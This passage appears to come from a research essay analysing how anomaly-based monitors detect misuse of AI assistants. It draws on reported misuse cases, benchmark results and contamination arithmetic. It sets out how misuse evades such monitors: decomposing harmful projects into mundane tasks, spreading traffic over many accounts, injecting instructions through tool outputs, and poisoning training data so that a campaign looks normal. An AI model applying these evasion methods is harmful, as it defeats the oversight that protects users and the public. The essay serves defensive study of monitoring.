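An AI assistant provider could likewise use the flags that a checker confirms as benign to train a guard model as well as retrain the anomaly detector. Sophos's labels may have been unusually reliable, because a command line specifies what the computer will do, whereas a prompt may not reveal what its author intends.

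## Misuse that resembles ordinary use

A one-class monitor catches misuse only if the misuse looks different from benign use in the numbers that the monitor reads. Trust The Typical assumes that it nearly always will. To see what happens otherwise, suppose a share $\lambda$ of misuse has exactly the same distribution as benign use. The monitor flags that share no more often than it flags benign requests, so even if it catches all the rest,

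$$\text{TPR} \le \lambda \times \text{FPR} + (1 - \lambda), \qquad \text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $\lambda$ is one half, no boundary can catch more than 52.5% of misuse at a 5% false positive rate or have an AUROC above 0.75. The same limit applies to a guard model given the same numbers. The guard model can get closer to the limit, though, because training on labelled examples lets it use small differences that a one-class method does not.

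### The case for unusual misuse

Providers train their assistants to refuse harmful requests, so people often have to reword such requests to get an answer, and the new wording tends to be odd. Earlier results mostly fit this account. At a 5% false positive rate, MTK caught most GCG jailbreaks, which contain strange strings of characters. Trust The Typical did much better on offensive posts than on HarmBench, where most prompts ask plainly for something harmful.

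But refusals also block obvious misuse more reliably than misuse that looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian actor built surveillance tools with Claude. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the project into small web-development tasks. If that pattern is common, the misuse that gets past refusals will look more like ordinary use as refusals improve.

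In its discussion of biology, Anthropic adds that openly malicious actors are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones hide their purpose. The assumption that misuse is atypical may therefore be most accurate for the least dangerous actors.

### Three cases

Anthropic did not test one-class detectors on these operations, so what follows is inferred from its descriptions. Those descriptions cover only misuse that the company found, and it chose the most notable cases.

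A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to source goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The work consisted of supplier searches, requests for quotations in three languages, and tender documents, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". It was misuse because of who would receive the goods. A prompt-level region that covered ordinary purchasing would have accepted nearly all of it. Some briefings openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls, but a compliance officer's questions use much the same vocabulary. An account-level region would probably have accepted the account too, because its mix of tasks matched a purchasing department's.

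The second case is a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Claude played many of the people on them, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's standing instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. A prompt-level region that included companion apps would have had to include these conversations too.

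The studio's volume, about 170,000 messages a day, was a better clue. But the studio spread its traffic over many accounts, so an account-level region would probably have flagged it only if the provider had already linked those accounts. A successful, honest companion app could also have had the same volume.

Misuse was more clearly atypical in a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who collected Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's models. They added the same prompt to every request and, at the peak, sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A one-class model of individual prompts might have placed the added prompt outside its normal region when it first appeared. But the accounts averaged at most about 860 requests a day each, which is unremarkable for an automated customer.

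It is very unusual for thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts to send the same prompt, but a score computed for one request or one account does not measure repetition across accounts. If these requests enter the training data, a one-class method could even learn to treat them as normal.

### What set the most dangerous accounts apart

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, provide evidence against the theory that the most dangerous accounts do the widest range of suspicious things, which would be a reason for an account-level monitor to look for breadth instead. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's intent and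 skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm.

The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. The most dangerous actor, who ran an espionage campaign and scored 100, used 30. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. This actor stood out by having an AI agent link the techniques together and carry out most of the campaign by itself.

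The type of technique was more informative than the number of techniques. The strongest marker was lateral movement, spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

The study compares banned accounts only with one another, so it does not show whether they resembled benign accounts. Many probably did not, since 560 of them used Claude to develop malware. A monitor trained only on benign use might have flagged most of those. But a score that rises with the number of unusual activities would have been a poor guide to which accounts to review first.

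### Misuse spread over many requests

When someone divides a harmful project into small tasks, the monitor may have to judge many requests together. Suppose anomaly scores have a standard deviation of 1, and misuse raises the average score by only $\delta$. A monitor adds up the scores of $n$ requests from one account, of which $m$ are misuse. If it flags 5% of benign accounts, then

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\left(\frac{m\,\delta}{\sqrt{n}} - 1.645\right)$$

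where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table uses $\delta = 0.3$.

| Requests added up | Misuse among them | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 100 | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |

A score that is almost useless for one request becomes powerful when summed over 100 requests. The gain vanishes if 90 of the 100 are ordinary work, and summing doesn't help at all if $\delta$ is zero. The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, and that assumption fails for cases like the midwife's questions in Swahili.

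Analyzing larger units, such as groups of linked accounts, does not always improve detection. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for armed drones, but eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. Pooling all nine would have diluted the evidence from the one account used for weapons work.

In some fields, even a full record of the conversations may not be enough to distinguish misuse from ordinary use. Research on toxins can lead to a painkiller or a weapon, and the text may look the same in both cases. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot allow the beneficial work while blocking the harmful work, and that providers also need evidence about who the user is and where they work.

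### Whether and when monitors catch it

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents that use tools such as email. In the decomposition track, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. In the injection track, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for example in an email it opens. The benign transcripts in this track also contain such instructions, but the agent refuses to follow them.

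The benchmark measures whether a monitor flags a harmful transcript and whether its first flag falls within the "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the goal. In one transcript, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it passes on stolen data. The median window is 10 messages long in the decomposition track and 2 in the injection track.

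The table gives results for four monitors that use the language model Gemma 4. "Caught" is the share of harmful transcripts flagged, and "in time" is the share whose first flag falls inside the window, both at a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUROC | Caught | In time | Injection: AUROC | Caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message; its action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
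| Whole conversation; intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Whole conversation; agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Extracted quotations; agent's latest action | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged the tasks' intent performed close to chance on injections, and its false positive rate never fell below 63%. This makes sense because malicious instructions appear in both the harmful and the benign transcripts, which differ in what the agent does next. A one-class method that flags strange text would probably fail in the same way.

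In the decomposition track, nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. With most models, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful step.

Reading only the agent's latest message gave an AUROC of 0.904 on decomposition, so many of the harmful transcripts must have contained a step that looked suspicious by itself, which makes them easier to detect than the procurement case. A single Gemma model also wrote all the agents' messages and most of the tool outputs. The timing results are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the share caught in time by about 12 percentage points on average for Gemma in the decomposition track.

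All 17 configurations were either guard models or language models prompted to look for harm, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about one-class methods. It does show that reading a longer record is not enough unless the monitor also judges the right thing.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Monitoring for misuse across requests requires retaining them. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of prompts and responses for its most capable models, which many regulated companies found hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company adopted the policy because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each interaction and then deletes it will miss the pattern.

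Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage instead, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse or of agents exceeding their instructions. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) dates the public beta to 23 November 2026.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), a detection gives the customer's security team a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot access the data behind it.

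Exame notes that the coverage applies to requests sent through Anthropic's main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The customer's staff cannot directly read the protected safety records, so they may need their own logs to investigate a case.

Anthropic names some of the signals its detection system uses, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, but it does not explain how the system computes a flag or give any error rates. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the September announcement also left out how much traffic history the system analyses at once. The system could miss an attacker who works slowly if it analyses only a short history.

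Anomaly detection is a natural way to catch the use of stolen credentials, because a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time but differ from the owner's past use. It is unknown whether the system makes that comparison. Anthropic has promised not to train models or classifiers on the data. If that promise covers one-class methods, it would rule out fitting a boundary to each customer's traffic.

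### Harmful changes inside the benign range

A small controlled experiment shows how an anomaly detector can miss harm even when it is given the harmful item itself. Some AI agents design screens as they work by sending a description of buttons, forms and data displays to a program that draws them. In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) generated 3,000 benign descriptions and altered benign ones to make 1,000 harmful ones. For example, a button that appears to show an invoice might instead delete the user's account.

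They described each screen with 18 numbers, such as its size, its nesting depth and how often its labels and actions conflicted, then tested three detectors on 600 benign and 200 harmful screens. The table's false-alarm figure for the isolation forest is calculated from its reported precision.

| Detector | Training data | Harmful screens caught | Benign screens flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
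| Isolation forest | Benign and harmful, without labels | 87 | 28 | 0.822 |
| Autoencoder | Benign only | 147 | 39 | 0.863 |
| Random forest | Benign and harmful, with labels | 148 | 3 | 0.952 |

The isolation forest missed more than half of the harmful screens. Changing one or two buttons on a screen with about 20 components hardly affects the 18 numbers, so the altered screen stays within the benign range.

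Training on labelled data did not fully solve this problem. The random forest caught every screen with an abnormal layout, but most of its misses were screens with relabelled buttons or subtly misdirected data. It caught only one more harmful screen than the autoencoder but raised a thirteenth as many false alarms. Uddin and Hajira suggest another change in the unit being scored, from whole screens to individual components.

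Uddin and Hajira relied partly on harmful examples to choose their autoencoder. They rejected a wider version partly because it reconstructed attacks too well, which a provider without known attacks could not have determined. All the screens were artificial, and the study used a single split of the data.

### When misuse becomes part of "normal"

A quarter of the isolation forest's training screens were harmful, which may explain part of its gap with the autoencoder. Misuse left in supposedly benign training data is known as contamination. If it makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples, the monitor learns

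$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0(x) + \varepsilon\,p_1(x)$$

instead of $p_0(x)$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are again the shares of legitimate use and misuse near a request $x$.

Misuse in the training data weakens a monitor much more when it is concentrated in one campaign than when it is scattered. Suppose 1% of the training examples are misuse, and half of that misuse comes from one campaign of near-identical requests, in a region that holds 0.01% of legitimate use. That region then holds 0.51% of the training data. If the anomaly score is $-\log$ of the region's share, the campaign's score falls from 9.2 to 5.3, the same as for a legitimate task that makes up 0.51% of the data. If all the misuse were instead spread evenly over 1,000 such regions, the score in each would fall only to 9.1.

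Contamination also affects the threshold. Suppose 1,000 held-out requests include ten cases of undetected misuse that receive the ten highest scores. A threshold meant to flag 1% of benign use would flag only those ten, so any misuse that scored slightly lower would pass. The effect is small at a 5% target, because 40 of the 50 flagged requests are benign.

Slack lets SVDD leave some training examples outside the boundary, so it can exclude isolated cases of misuse. If 1% of the examples are misuse far from everything else and $\nu$ is 0.05, SVDD can exclude them all, along with some benign examples. But it excludes examples based on where they lie, with no information about whether they are harmful.

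Suppose benign use forms 198 tight, well-separated groups, each with 0.5% of the examples, and one misuse campaign supplies the other 1%. If the campaign is as compact as each benign group, it is twice as dense. A cleaning method that discarded the sparsest 5% of the data would remove ten benign groups and keep the campaign. SVDD with a narrow Gaussian kernel would also keep it.

The provider can also clean the data with a guard model. If 0.1% of 165,000 examples are misuse, and the guard model catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of benign use, deleting everything it flags removes about 150 cases of misuse and 1,650 legitimate examples. Many of those legitimate examples would probably come from fields such as security testing and medicine, so the monitor would raise more false alarms about customers in those fields. If the guard model recognised only 20% of the misuse, about 130 cases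 would remain in the data.

Waiting also helps, because the provider can leave out traffic from accounts it has since banned. Stolen credentials complicate this. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist whose requests on stolen keys were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Deleting all traffic on those keys to remove the misuse would also delete the owners' requests.

Removing every example of misuse from the training data would not help where misuse and legitimate use overlap. In Kenya, one actor used Claude to write batches of 50 political posts designed to look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found the operation after a tip from OpenAI. If a provider deleted all the political posts from its training data, the advertisements and other people's ordinary political writing would remain, and the posts would probably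 still fall within a region drawn around the remaining data.
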